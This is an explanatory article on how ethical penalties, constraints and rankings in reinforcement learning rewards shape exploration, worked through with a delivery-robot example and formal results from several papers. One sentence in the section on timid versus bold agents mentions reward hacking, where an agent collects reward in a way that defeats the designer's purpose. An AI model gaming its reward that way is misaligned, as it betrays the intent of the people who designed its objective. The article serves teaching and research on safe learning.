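# Ethical constraints in reward functions and their effect on exploration

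## What reward, exploration and harm during learning mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. Developers have used the method to train game-playing programs and robots, and in the later stages of training language models.

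Designers who want such an agent to avoid harm, or to treat people fairly, usually change the reward. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, reviewed research on ethical behaviour in these agents up to January 2024. They listed 22 papers that modified the reward function and eight that modified the policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions. An agent learns only from what it tries. A reward that punishes some actions changes which actions the agent tries, so it affects the learning as well as the resulting behaviour.

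### A delivery robot and its numbers

A robot carrying parcels across a busy square, from a depot to a door, can cut through the crowd, go round the edge, or stay where it is. The state is the robot's situation at a given moment, including its position and the people nearby. In each state the policy selects an action, and the environment responds with a reward and a new state.

Most of the theory treats such a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for what happens next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the agent doesn't need to remember how it got there. The model fits real squares imperfectly, since a child behind a kiosk is part of the situation even if no sensor detects her. A variant, the constrained Markov decision process, tracks costs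 such as collisions separately from the reward.

One run of the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a delivery earns 10, γ is 0.9, and the trip takes four steps through the crowd or eight round the edge. The return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 through the crowd and 0.9⁷ × 10 = 4.78 round the edge. A robot that maximises return drives through the crowd, because the reward contains no term for the people in it.

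Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, shows the effect of the discount factor γ using a corridor of five positions with a single reward at one end. With γ = 0, only the step that enters the goal has any value, so the agent ignores rewards further off. With γ = 1, every step has the same value because the agent can always reach the goal eventually, so the values don't favor either direction. With γ = 0.9, the agent takes the shortest path to the goal. Murphy leaves the choice of γ to the designer, like the choice of reward. This choice matters ethically because discounting can make delayed harm count for very little. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 100 for harm that appears forty steps later counts for only about 1.5 when the agent chooses its action.

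The robot does not know any of these returns when it starts, and has to estimate them. The value of an action, written Q(s, a), is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. For the best possible policy the values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

where R(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, E is the average over what that state might be, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. The equation passes consequences backwards. A step that earns nothing has value because it leads towards a delivery, and a penalty for hitting someone in the middle of the square lowers the value of the turn that led there.

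The designer now subtracts 100 whenever a sensor registers a collision. Suppose the robot hits someone on one trip in five through the crowd and on one trip in a hundred round the edge, always at the second step, and still delivers the parcel. The expected return falls to 7.29 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 = −10.71 through the crowd and to 4.78 − 0.01 × 0.9 × 100 = 3.88 round the edge. Staying put earns 0, so the best policy is now to go round the edge.

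### How an agent explores

The robot may not discover this. The obvious strategy is the greedy one, which always takes the action with the highest current estimate. *Learning to Play* (2026) likens it to following the same route to the supermarket every time. *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) points out that an unlucky early sample can make the best action look worse than a mediocre one. The agent then keeps choosing the mediocre action and leaves the best one "starved of data".

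Such bad luck misleads the robot much more when the penalty is large. Suppose the robot's first trip round the edge is the one in a hundred that incurs the penalty. The return is 4.78 − 90 = −85.22, and staying in the depot looks far better. If a trip through the crowd has also gone badly, a greedy robot never leaves the depot again. The remedy is exploration, which means trying actions whose value is uncertain in order to learn about them. Three forms are common.

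The simplest method is random deviation. Under an ε-greedy rule, the agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random. With ε = 0.1 and three options, the robot in the depot randomly chooses the edge once in thirty episodes. If it keeps a plain average of its returns, it needs eighteen clean trips to bring that route's average back above zero, which takes about 540 episodes. In that time it also picks the crowd about eighteen times and hits someone on three or four of those trips. Murphy notes two more weaknesses. The rule keeps exploring at the same rate unless the designer lowers ε over time, and it can produce "dithering", in which the agent keeps changing course and never follows an unfamiliar path far enough to learn where it leads. One fix for dithering is to repeat the randomly chosen action for several steps.

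Another approach is optimism about actions the agent has not tried. The agent starts with high estimates for every action and lowers them with experience, so it rules an action out only after strong negative evidence. Alternatively, the designer adds a bonus to the reward that shrinks as the agent repeats an action, commonly in proportion to 1/√N after N tries. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) treats optimism as a general design principle. In the simplest setting, repeated choice among A options over T rounds, an optimistic algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) achieves the best possible growth rate of regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best option. That rate is of order √(AT). Regret includes the harm from a collision only to the extent that the reward does, and an optimistic robot will deliberately drive into a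 crowd because it has not tried doing so before.

The last common form is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for varied behaviour. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices:

H = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. H is zero for a robot that always does the same thing and about 1.10 for one that divides its choices evenly among three options. The designer multiplies H by a weight α and adds it to the reward. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) draws the contrast with optimism: UCB's bonus follows what the agent is uncertain about, while the entropy bonus depends only on how spread out its choices are.

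In a one-off choice, the best policy under an entropy bonus picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/α). Murphy calls this rule Boltzmann exploration and compares it with ε-greedy at ε = 0.1. With two actions, ε-greedy picks the weaker one 5% of the time, whether their estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 1 and 9. The Boltzmann rule, at a temperature of 1, picks the weaker action 45% of the time in the first case and hardly ever in the second.

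With accurate estimates and α = 1, the delivery robot enters the crowd about once in two million episodes, compared with once in thirty under ε-greedy. But after the unlucky first trip round the edge, the same formula makes it almost never try the edge again, so it has almost no chance to correct its mistaken estimate of that route.

### Three questions that people run together

An ethical reward raises three separate questions: whether the best policy under the modified reward is acceptable, whether the agent finds that policy, and what harm it does while learning. Arguments about ethical rewards often confuse these questions, although the robot can fail on any one of them alone. With a penalty of 5 instead of 100, it may learn perfectly and then drive through the crowd, because that route still earns more reward. With a penalty of 100, the best policy is acceptable, but after one bad morning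 the robot stays in the depot instead of following it. A robot that eventually learns to go round the edge every day may have hit several people first.

Robots that behave very differently during training can have the same collision count. A robot that never leaves the depot has no collisions, and neither does one that went round the edge from the start and had no bad luck. To tell them apart, an evaluator also needs the number of deliveries, and separate figures for the training period and the finished policy.

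*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave a much-cited early statement of the difference between a bad objective and a harmful learning process. It described five research problems about accidents, including side effects. For example, an agent rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. The designer can penalise that, but may not be able to list everything else in the room that the agent could break. An objective with such gaps leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

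Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as a separate problem. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. The robot's objective may be entirely correct, and the harm comes from its ignorance of what its actions will do. Amodei and colleagues observed that ε-greedy and R-max, an optimistic method, make no attempt to avoid dangerous situations. They also thought that more sophisticated methods, which stick to one exploratory plan for a long stretch, could do more damage than random moves. They called safe exploration arguably the most studied of their five problems. A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated test environments, defined it as respecting safety constraints during the initial learning period as well as in normal operation.

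The importance of harm during learning depends on where the agent learns. A collision in a simulator injures no one, and the agent learns from it. A developer may reasonably let a simulated robot hit simulated pedestrians thousands of times if the finished policy does not hit real ones. Amodei and colleagues contrast an Atari game, where the worst outcome is some lost score, with a robot helicopter, which can fly into the ground. Some real mistakes also leave the agent in a state it cannot get out of, which ends its learning. A system that learns from live decisions about people, such as whom to offer a loan, exposes those people to the effects of its exploration.

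Simulators reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction*, point out that reinforcement learning needs a great deal of experience even in simple environments, which is why developers usually begin in simulation. But a simulator can misrepresent the world. If simulated pedestrians step aside more readily than real ones do, the robot will learn a policy unsuited to the people in the square. Tennant and colleagues consider social settings especially hard to simulate, and most ethical norms apply in those settings. Amodei and colleagues expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary.

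### Too timid or too bold

Critics of penalties make two complaints that seem to contradict each other. Some say penalties make agents avoid useful actions along with harmful ones. Others say penalties fail to restrain agents, either because an agent will still act harmfully whenever the task reward outweighs the penalty, or because it finds a way to collect the reward that defeats the designer's purpose (reward hacking).

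Tennant and colleagues describe both kinds of failure, but in different designs. Their timid machines follow fixed rules. They cite an Isaac Asimov story in which a robot stands motionless because moving in either direction would make it more likely to break a law, and experiments in which "ethical" robots reached a deadlock. Their unrestrained machines are learning agents that earn high reward without behaving safely. The deadlocks suggest that a penalty in the reward could also make a learning agent timid, but they are only an analogy because those robots followed fixed rules.

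Both complaints can nevertheless be true of a single method. In the delivery example only the size of the penalty has to change:

| Penalty per collision | Expected return through the crowd | Expected return round the edge | Return for staying put | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.39 | 4.74 | 0 | Through the crowd |
| 100 | −10.71 | 3.88 | 0 | Round the edge |
| 1,000 | −172.71 | −4.22 | 0 | Stay in the depot |

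Leaving aside problems with exploration, the robot's best policy is to cut through the crowd at any penalty below about 15 and to stay in the depot at any penalty above about 531. At a penalty of 100, one unlucky trip can still lead the robot to stay in the depot, even though that isn't the best policy.

The thresholds also depend on collision rates, which change over time and which the designer seldom knows beforehand. If the square empties a little, and the robot hits someone on one crossing in twenty instead of one in five, the lower threshold rises from about 15 to about 70. With a penalty of 50, the robot would avoid the square when it is busy but cross it when it is quieter.

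## Penalties, constraints and rankings

A penalty of the right size made the delivery robot go around the edge of the square, but the right size depended on how crowded the square was. Designers have other ways to put a norm into the objective. Some adjust the size of the penalty during training, and others don't use a penalty.

### How each method works

The simplest method is a fixed penalty β, like the robot's 100 per collision, for every violation that the detector (the code that decides whether one has occurred) registers:

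R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − β · c(s, a)

The function c(s, a) is 1 if action a in state s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises J_R − β · J_C, where J_R is its expected return and J_C is its expected discounted number of violations. The weight β sets how much expected return the agent will give up to reduce J_C by one.

Potential-based shaping looks like a penalty but has a different effect. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations*, as a way to guide learning. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each step

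F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the crowd has a potential of −50 and everywhere else has 0. With γ = 0.9, the robot loses 45 as it enters the crowd, gains 5 on each of two steps inside, and gains 50 as it leaves. Discounted to the start of the trip, the total is −45 + 4.5 + 4.05 + 36.45 = 0, so the later gains cancel the initial loss.

The same cancellation happens on every route. Each step takes away the potential that the previous step added, so if the potential is zero when the episode ends, only the starting state's potential remains, which the route can't change. Shaping therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, so it can't impose a norm. It can still help a learner, for example by giving it a small gain for each step towards the door long before its first delivery. A low potential in the crowd may also keep a beginner out for a while, until it learns that leaving the crowd gives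 back what entering took away.

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), with its separate count of violations, replaces the price with a limit. The designer asks for the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where d is the budget. The usual way to train such an agent is to turn the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

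The agent improves its policy against the current λ. The training program then measures the violations and updates the weight, with a step size η:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d))

The penalty weight λ rises while the agent exceeds its violation budget and falls while the agent is under it. It never drops below zero, because a negative weight would reward violations. A budget of one collision in fifty trips means the same thing in a busy square and a quiet one, although λ has to readjust when the square changes.

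In a weighted sum, the designer writes a separate ethical reward R_E and adds it to the task reward R_0:

R = w_0 · R_0 + w_E · R_E

The fixed penalty is the special case in which R_E is −1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The general form can also reward good conduct, such as giving way to someone in a wheelchair. The drawback is that enough good conduct can then offset a violation.

A ranking has no exchange rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define several. In the strictest, the lexicographic ranking, the agent compares policies by ethical return and looks at task return only to break exact ties. A delivery robot under that rule never leaves the depot, because even the route round the edge carries a small risk of collision and no number of deliveries can make up for it. A milder version sets a threshold k for the ethical return J_E. Policy π₂ beats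 π₁ if

J_E(π₁) < k and J_E(π₁) < J_E(π₂), or both reach k and J_R(π₁) < J_R(π₂)

so task return counts only once the norm is met. When some policy can meet the limit, this ranking and the CMDP agree on which policy is best. When none can, the CMDP has no solution, while the ranking still picks out the policy that comes closest.

### A budget that no fixed penalty can meet

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action A gives a reward of 10 and causes 1 unit of harm, while action B gives a reward of 4 and causes none. The agent may cause at most 0.5 units of harm on average.

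If the agent picks A with probability p, it earns 4 + 6p and causes p units of harm. The best policy within the budget has p = 0.5 and earns 7. Replacing the budget with a penalty of β per unit of harm makes A worth 10 − β and leaves B worth 4. If β is below 6, the agent always picks A and causes twice the permitted harm. If β is above 6, it always picks B and earns 3 less than the best policy within the budget. If β is exactly 6, it is indifferent between all values of p, so the penalty gives it no reason to choose p = 0.5.

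The Lagrange multiplier has the same problem. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 5 to keep the arithmetic short, and the agent switches to the best action after every update. It picks A at λ = 0, 2.5 and 5, exceeding the budget by 0.5 each time. At 7.5 it switches to B, which brings λ back to 5, and it alternates from then on. Over many rounds it averages 0.5 units of harm and a return of 7, as intended. But at any moment the policy is either "always A" or "always B", so a developer who stops training and deploys the latest version gets one of those. To deploy the mixture, the developer can save the policies from training and draw one at random for each episode, or use a method that adjusts the probability of each action gradually.

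Skalse and Abate illustrate the same fact with rock-paper-scissors. No ordinary reward function makes playing each move with equal probability the only optimal policy, because an optimal policy mixes actions only if they are equally good, and then every other mixture of them is also optimal.

### What a sweep over weights leaves out

Designers who don't know the right weight often train agents at many different weights and choose the result they like best. This sweep can miss good options. For example, the delivery robot could also take a route across a corner of the square, which takes six steps and leads to a collision on one trip in eight. Its return before any penalty is 5.90, compared with 7.29 for the crowd route and 4.78 for the edge route. The corner route beats the edge route only at penalties below about 10.8 and the crowd route only at penalties above about 20.5, so it can't beat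 both at the same penalty. The sweep therefore never selects the corner route, although it would be the best single route for a designer who tolerates one collision in seven trips.

Each policy can be plotted as a point, with its task return on one axis and its ethical return on the other. The convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make if it were stretched around the points. Maximising a weighted sum of the two returns is equivalent to moving a straight line outwards until it last touches the points. That last contact is always on the hull, so no choice of weights selects a policy inside the outline.

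A robot that randomly picks the route through the crowd on about 60% of days and the route around the edge on the rest hits people as often as one that always takes the corner route, and its average return is 6.30. If only averages matter, losing the corner route does no harm. The loss does matter if the designer has to commit to one route, or objects to deciding at random each day whether the robot drives through the crowd.

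### Computing a weight that is large enough

A weighted sum of task and ethical rewards can suffice when the norm requires the best achievable conduct rather than an intermediate level set by a budget. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) gives a procedure, ethical embedding, that finds a weight at which every optimal policy is ethical.

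They illustrate it with a small game about civility. Two agents walk to work across a grid, and garbage blocks the learning agent's path. That agent can throw the garbage aside, which may hit the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer. Its task reward is 20 at its destination and −1 everywhere else.

The designer first describes a moral value as a list of norms that prohibit, permit or oblige actions, and a scale from −1 to 1 that rates how praiseworthy actions are. An action can therefore count as good without being a duty. The ethical reward is −1 for every norm broken, plus the rating of any praiseworthy action. In the game, the agent receives −1 for hitting the other agent and +1 for using the bin. An ethical policy breaks no norm and receives as much reward for praiseworthy actions as any policy can. The designer aims for the ethical policy with the highest task return.

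Next, an existing algorithm called Convex Hull Value Iteration computes the hull, which in this game contains three policies:

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Ethical weights at which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throws the garbage aside, whoever is there | 4.67 | −0.50 | 0 to 5.2 |
| Avoids hitting the other agent | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Takes the garbage to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

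As the weight grows, the optimum moves through these policies in order of ethical return. The last rival of the most ethical policy is therefore the runner-up, and only those two need comparing:

0.59 + 0.24 · w_E > 1.43 + 0.12 · w_E

This gives w_E > 0.84 / 0.12 = 7. The designer picks a slightly higher value, such as 7.1, and trains an ordinary agent on the combined reward.

*Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, proves that a sufficient weight always exists under these assumptions. A finite task has finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state. Each unethical policy falls short of the maximum ethical reward by a fixed amount, so a large enough weight makes it score below an ethical policy, and the largest of these weights is enough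 for all of them. The required weight depends on the scale of the two rewards, so with ethical rewards of 10 instead of 1, the workshop paper's threshold was 0.7 instead of 7. At a weight of 0.71, an agent exploring by the ε-greedy rule settled on the bin in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions, and some of them are demanding:

- An ethical policy has to exist. If the agent could reach three more pieces of garbage only by hitting someone, it would earn 3 for the bin and lose 1 for the blow, and the ethical reward itself would favour the blow. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues rule such cases out by requiring that one policy achieve the best possible score on both parts.
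- The norms must not conflict. The procedure handles a single moral value and sets genuine dilemmas aside.
- The designer needs a complete model of a finite task, including the probabilities of what happens next, in order to compute the hull.
- The agent has to find the optimal policy.

The procedure's main practical limitation is that it needs a complete model of the environment. A designer who can compute the hull has already computed the ethical policy on it, so the agent has little left to learn. The procedure is more useful as a proof that a sufficient weight exists than as a way to find one in an unfamiliar environment.

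The last assumption is fragile when the weight is as small as possible, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues aim for to minimize changes to the original task. At a weight of 7.1, the bin policy scores 2.294 and the runner-up 2.282. An agent on a small grid can detect this gap of 0.012, but one that relies on rough estimates in a large environment may well miss it. A bigger weight widens the gap but also increases the penalty for every violation during training, which affects exploration, as the next section discusses. The guarantee also covers only the finished policy, so the agent can still throw garbage at people while it learns and incur the penalty.

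### What a single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate ask when a scalar Markovian reward, a single number that depends only on the present state and action, can rank all policies from worst to best in the same order as a given objective. For objectives that combine several returns, they find that it can do so only if the objective amounts to a weighted sum of those returns.

The proof relies mainly on the fact that a policy's expected return is a linear function of how often, after discounting, the policy takes each action in each state. This holds for the task return, the ethical return and the return of any single reward meant to replace them. Because all three are linear, a replacement return that depends on these frequencies only through the task and ethical returns must be a weighted sum of the two. Skalse and Abate compare the result to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved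 in 1955 about combining individuals' preferences into those of a group.

Under this result, a single reward cannot reproduce either ranking described above. It also cannot rank policies by their worst score on any objective, or by how many objectives reach their thresholds. The exceptions are trivial. For instance, a single reward can reproduce the threshold ranking if every policy already meets the threshold, if no policy can exceed it, or if the task reward and the ethical reward order all policies identically.

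This is consistent with ethical embedding, which only requires the right policy to rank first. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can make any policy with one definite action per state the only optimal one, by giving a reward of 0 for the actions it takes and −1 for all others. They care about the whole ranking because agents in complex environments seldom reach the optimum. In the delivery robot example, with a penalty of 20 per collision, the edge ranks first at 4.60, the crowd second at 3.69 and staying in the depot last at 0. A robot that fails to discover the edge will therefore choose the crowd, where it hits someone on one trip in five. A designer who puts safety first would want staying in the depot to rank above the crowd.

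Skalse and Abate also examine norms about what an agent could do, which they call modal. Their example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which requires the agent to keep a return possible but not to make one. Many ordinary duties have this form. For example, a delivery robot shouldn't park where an ambulance couldn't get past, whether or not an ambulance comes. For any one environment, a designer can write a reward that ranks policies correctly, in this case by listing all the bad parking spots, but the list would be wrong if the layout changed. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward ranks policies correctly in every environment, unless the norm doesn't actually depend on what is possible.

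They sketch, but do not implement, a way to train an agent on such norms. The agent learns a second set of values for how well it could still return to the start, and scales its task reward by them. For rankings and constraints, they point to existing training algorithms, so the limits apply to what one reward can express, not necessarily to reinforcement learning in general.

### One violation in every episode, or ten in every tenth

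Averages also hide how violations are distributed across episodes. Suppose one agent commits one violation in every episode, and another commits ten in every tenth episode and none in between. Both average one violation per episode. Ignoring discounting, a fixed penalty per violation reduces their total reward by the same amount, and both satisfy a CMDP constraint with a limit of one expected violation per episode.

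To tell them apart, the designer can apply a utility function u to the number of violations N in each episode. The order of the operations is what counts:

- utility applied to averages: u(E[N])
- utility applied per episode: E[u(N)]

The utility u(N) = −N² treats ten violations at once as a hundred times worse than one. Applied to the average number of violations, it gives both agents −1. Applied to each episode and then averaged, it gives the steady agent −1 and the other 0.1 × (−100) = −10. That seems right if a hospital can treat one injured person a night but not ten. The ranking reverses if an episode instead scores 1 when it is free of violations and 0 otherwise, because the steady agent then gets 0 and the other gets 0.9. The average number of violations is therefore not enough to rank the agents, and the designer has to decide what the norm is meant to protect.

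A single reward can't usually supply the per-episode utility either. An agent that maximises expected return prefers a 50% chance of 11 to a certain 5, but a cautious designer might want the opposite. Skalse and Abate prove that, for discount factors of at least 0.5, two rewards whose returns rank all conceivable courses of events in the same order can differ only by a change of scale and a constant. The return of the second reward therefore can't be a curved function of the return of the first, which rules out the standard formulas that economists use for risk aversion. With the squared penalty, for example, the second violation in an episode must add a larger penalty than the first, but a reward that depends only on the present state and action penalises both equally. The proof covers all conceivable courses of events, and such a reward does exist in some particular environments. However,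 the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write it, and it would stop working elsewhere.

An alternative is to state the norm as a condition on whole runs instead of including it in the reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write norms as logical formulas about probabilities and search for the highest-return policy that satisfies the formula. The steady agent fails a requirement such as "with probability at least 0.85, the episode contains no violation", while the other agent meets it. Both fail if the figure is raised to 0.95. Makarova and Abbas concede that such thresholds can look arbitrary, but say engineers often derive them from component failure rates.

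Their motivating example is a home care robot that has to help someone shower, make breakfast and give a reminder about medication. The fastest order may conflict with the expectation that breakfast follows the shower on most days and medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. They think a reward that balances all this is too easy to get wrong. Their algorithm finds a policy that no small change improves, but this may not be the best policy overall.

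### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, an old claim associated with the computer scientist Richard Sutton that maximising the expected sum of a single number can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton defended a strong form of it in 2021. Vamplew and colleagues answered in 2022 with *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough*, and Makarova and Abbas side with these critics.

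Defenders can answer many of the counterexamples well by adding information to the state. For example, the state can include a running count of violations, with a penalty of 1 for the first violation in an episode, 3 for the second, 5 for the third and so on. The total penalty for N violations is then N², which matches the per-episode utility that seemed impossible to express, and the reward again depends only on the present state and action. Reward machines, small automata that track what has happened so far, do this systematically.

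The reply works even for the half-and-half policy. Suppose the count carries over from one episode to the next, and the agent receives a large penalty for taking action A when that would raise its average harm to date above 0.5. The best policy is then to alternate B, A, B, A, which gives an average reward of 7 in the long run and never exceeds the budget.

Skalse and Abate's theorems don't rule out adding a count to the agent's state, because they hold the states fixed. The dispute is therefore partly about whether adding the count makes it a different task. The agent also needs more experience, because it has to learn what to do at each value of the count, and the designer has to foresee what to count. Adding a count doesn't help with norms about what the agent could have done, unless the designer also adds those possibilities to the state by hand.

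Another defence of the single reward is that the norms themselves are incoherent. Under the standard axioms of rational choice, nobody can strictly prefer a coin toss between two options to each of them. The budget of 0.5 violates this, since it ranks the toss between A and B above A, which breaks the limit, and above B, which earns less. Lexicographic rankings violate a different axiom, because under them no gain can make up for even the smallest ethical loss.

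The argument has some force against a person who claims to care only about outcomes, but less against a regulator who caps a factory's yearly emissions. The cap is a rule about rates that many parties can check, and nobody offers it as a complete account of what is good. Many of the norms that designers are asked to build in are rules of this sort, and a CMDP expresses them more naturally. Skalse and Abate cite a 2022 result by Miura that supports using CMDPs here. When a task consists of a set of acceptable policies and a set of unacceptable ones, CMDPs can separate the two in strictly more cases than a single reward can.

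### Whether obeying a constraint is moral

Some philosophers object to combining a task reward with constraints. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, draw on metanormative theory, the study of what moral, prudential and other standards have in common. They argue that words such as "right" and "good" apply only relative to a standard, which the reward supplies in reinforcement learning. An agent's task reward resembles self-interest, so the policy that maximises it is at most prudent. Calling behaviour moral requires a separate reward that represents morality, which an agent pursuing a nonmoral reward under constraints may lack.

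Knoks and Slavkovik's main example is a 2019 version of Pac-Man by Noothigattu and colleagues, in which the "ethical" rule is not to eat ghosts. One policy maximises the score, another is learned from a reward inferred from demonstrations by players who avoid eating ghosts, and a third component decides at each moment which policy to follow. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that the inferred reward mixes points for eating dots with penalties for eating ghosts. It represents neither morality nor self-interest, so they see no principled basis for calling the resulting behaviour moral.

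This is a stronger objection to blended rewards than to constraints. A CMDP counts violations separately, and ethical embedding begins with a separate ethical reward. Although the embedding adds the two rewards together for training, the designer can still score the finished policy on the ethical one alone. Knoks and Slavkovik rate designs with several separate ethical rewards more highly, but they find two faults in ethical embedding's 2026 successor, which ranks several values in a fixed order. First, a fixed order can't reflect how priorities change with the situation. Saving a drowning child outweighs a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other situations a promise may outweigh someone's welfare. Second, the successor treats the agent's own achievement as an ethical value and sometimes ranks it above others.

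Knoks and Slavkovik do not claim that their criterion is decisive, and how much it matters in practice depends on the purpose. If the robot avoids a pedestrian, the pedestrian is unhurt whether or not philosophers would call the robot's behaviour moral. The objection matters more when someone asks why the robot acted as it did. Knoks and Slavkovik want the answer to give reasons, such as a promise made or a person in danger, but for an agent trained on one number there is little explanation beyond the fact that its action maximised the reward.

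Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, raises the related concern that attaching numbers to outcomes tends to commit the designer to consequentialism, the view that only consequences make an action right or wrong. This doesn't clearly hold for the civility game, where the penalty attaches to the act of hitting someone. But when the penalty is added to other rewards, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it, and people who believe in strict duties reject that trade-off.

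Dargasz's own design keeps moral reasoning separate from the reward. Her example is a robot that carries a package over a narrow bridge, where it might knock someone into the river or find someone already drowning. A separate module holds rules that link facts to duties. For example, a person on the bridge is a reason not to push past, and a person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue. Another rule can state which duty comes first when the robot can't fulfil both, and a human judge corrects the rules case by case. An action filter outside the reward can enforce the ban on pushing by blocking forbidden moves, but it can't make the robot carry out a rescue. Dargasz therefore treats rescue as a separate task that the robot has to learn by reinforcement.

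## Whether penalties suppress useful exploration

Critics of large penalties say that they stop an agent from finding good behaviour, and usually argue like this:

1. An agent learns only from what it tries.
2. A large penalty after one bad outcome sharply lowers its estimate of the action that led there.
3. The agent then rarely tries that action again.
4. It can therefore miss behaviour that is best even with the penalty counted in full.

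The delivery robot that stayed in its depot after one bad morning fits the argument that penalties suppress useful exploration, and some researchers start from that argument. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) notes that low collision penalties can make an agent reckless while high ones "can discourage exploration", and proposes an alternative. Whether the argument holds depends on how the agent explores, how it averages its experience and how long it trains.

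### One accident in a hundred trips

Suppose an agent can take a safe route that always gives a reward of 5, or a shortcut that gives 10 but ends in an accident on 1% of trips. After an accident, the agent receives a penalty instead of the reward. With a penalty of 30, the shortcut is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 30 = 9.6 on average. With a penalty of 300, it is worth 6.9. The shortcut is worth more on average than the safe route at any penalty below 490.

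The agent already knows what the safe route is worth, but its estimate for the shortcut starts at 0. After each trip along the shortcut it moves that estimate, Q, a tenth of the way towards the reward it has just received:

Q ← Q + 0.1 × (reward − Q)

The learning rate is 0.1. The agent explores ε-greedily with ε = 0.1, so on average it takes the worse-looking of the two routes in one episode out of 20.

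Without accidents, the estimate after n trips is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which is 4.69 after six trips and 5.22 after seven. The shortcut's estimate exceeds the safe route's after seven successes, or about 140 episodes. If the first trip ends in an accident, the estimate drops to −3 at a penalty of 30 and to −30 at a penalty of 300. The agent then needs ten successes (about 200 episodes) to prefer the shortcut at the lower penalty, and 20 successes (about 400 episodes) at the higher one.

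The penalty delays a useful discovery. The delay is fairly short because a constant learning rate makes old results fade quickly, and a tenfold increase in the penalty only doubles the recovery time. An agent that keeps a plain average weights all its results equally, so it would need eight successes (about 160 episodes) to recover at a penalty of 30 and 62 successes (about 1,240 episodes) at a penalty of 300.

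About 93 in 100 agents complete their first seven trips without an accident, and the size of the penalty does not affect how soon these agents adopt the shortcut.

The exploration rule matters more than the averaging. Under the Boltzmann rule, which favours actions with higher estimates, a low estimate also reduces the number of further tries:

| Experience so far | Estimate for the shortcut | Successes still needed | How often ε-greedy tries it | How often the Boltzmann rule tries it (temperature 1) |
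|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7 | 1 episode in 20 | 1 in about 150 |
| Accident on the first trip, penalty 30 | −3 | 10 | 1 in 20 | 1 in about 3,000 |
| Accident on the first trip, penalty 300 | −30 | 20 | 1 in 20 | Practically never |

Under the Boltzmann rule, the agent therefore rarely tries the shortcut again after the accident, but under ε-greedy it tries the shortcut just as often as before.

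Some training programs clip every reward to a fixed range such as −1 to 1, so penalties of 30 and 300 have the same effect on the agent.

### From a delay to a permanent loss

In a simulator, 260 extra episodes take almost no time to run. Q-learning, the method used here to estimate values, is known to converge to the right values for a penalty of any size, provided the agent keeps trying every action and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. So the argument against large penalties fails for this kind of agent when training is unlimited.

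In practice, training is finite, and designers often reduce exploration before it ends. If ε starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 0.5% after every episode, the agent will make only about ten random trips along the shortcut, however long it trains. About 87% of agents that have no accident adopt the shortcut at some point. Among agents that have an accident on the first trip, about 40% adopt it when the penalty is 30, but fewer than 1% do when it is 300.

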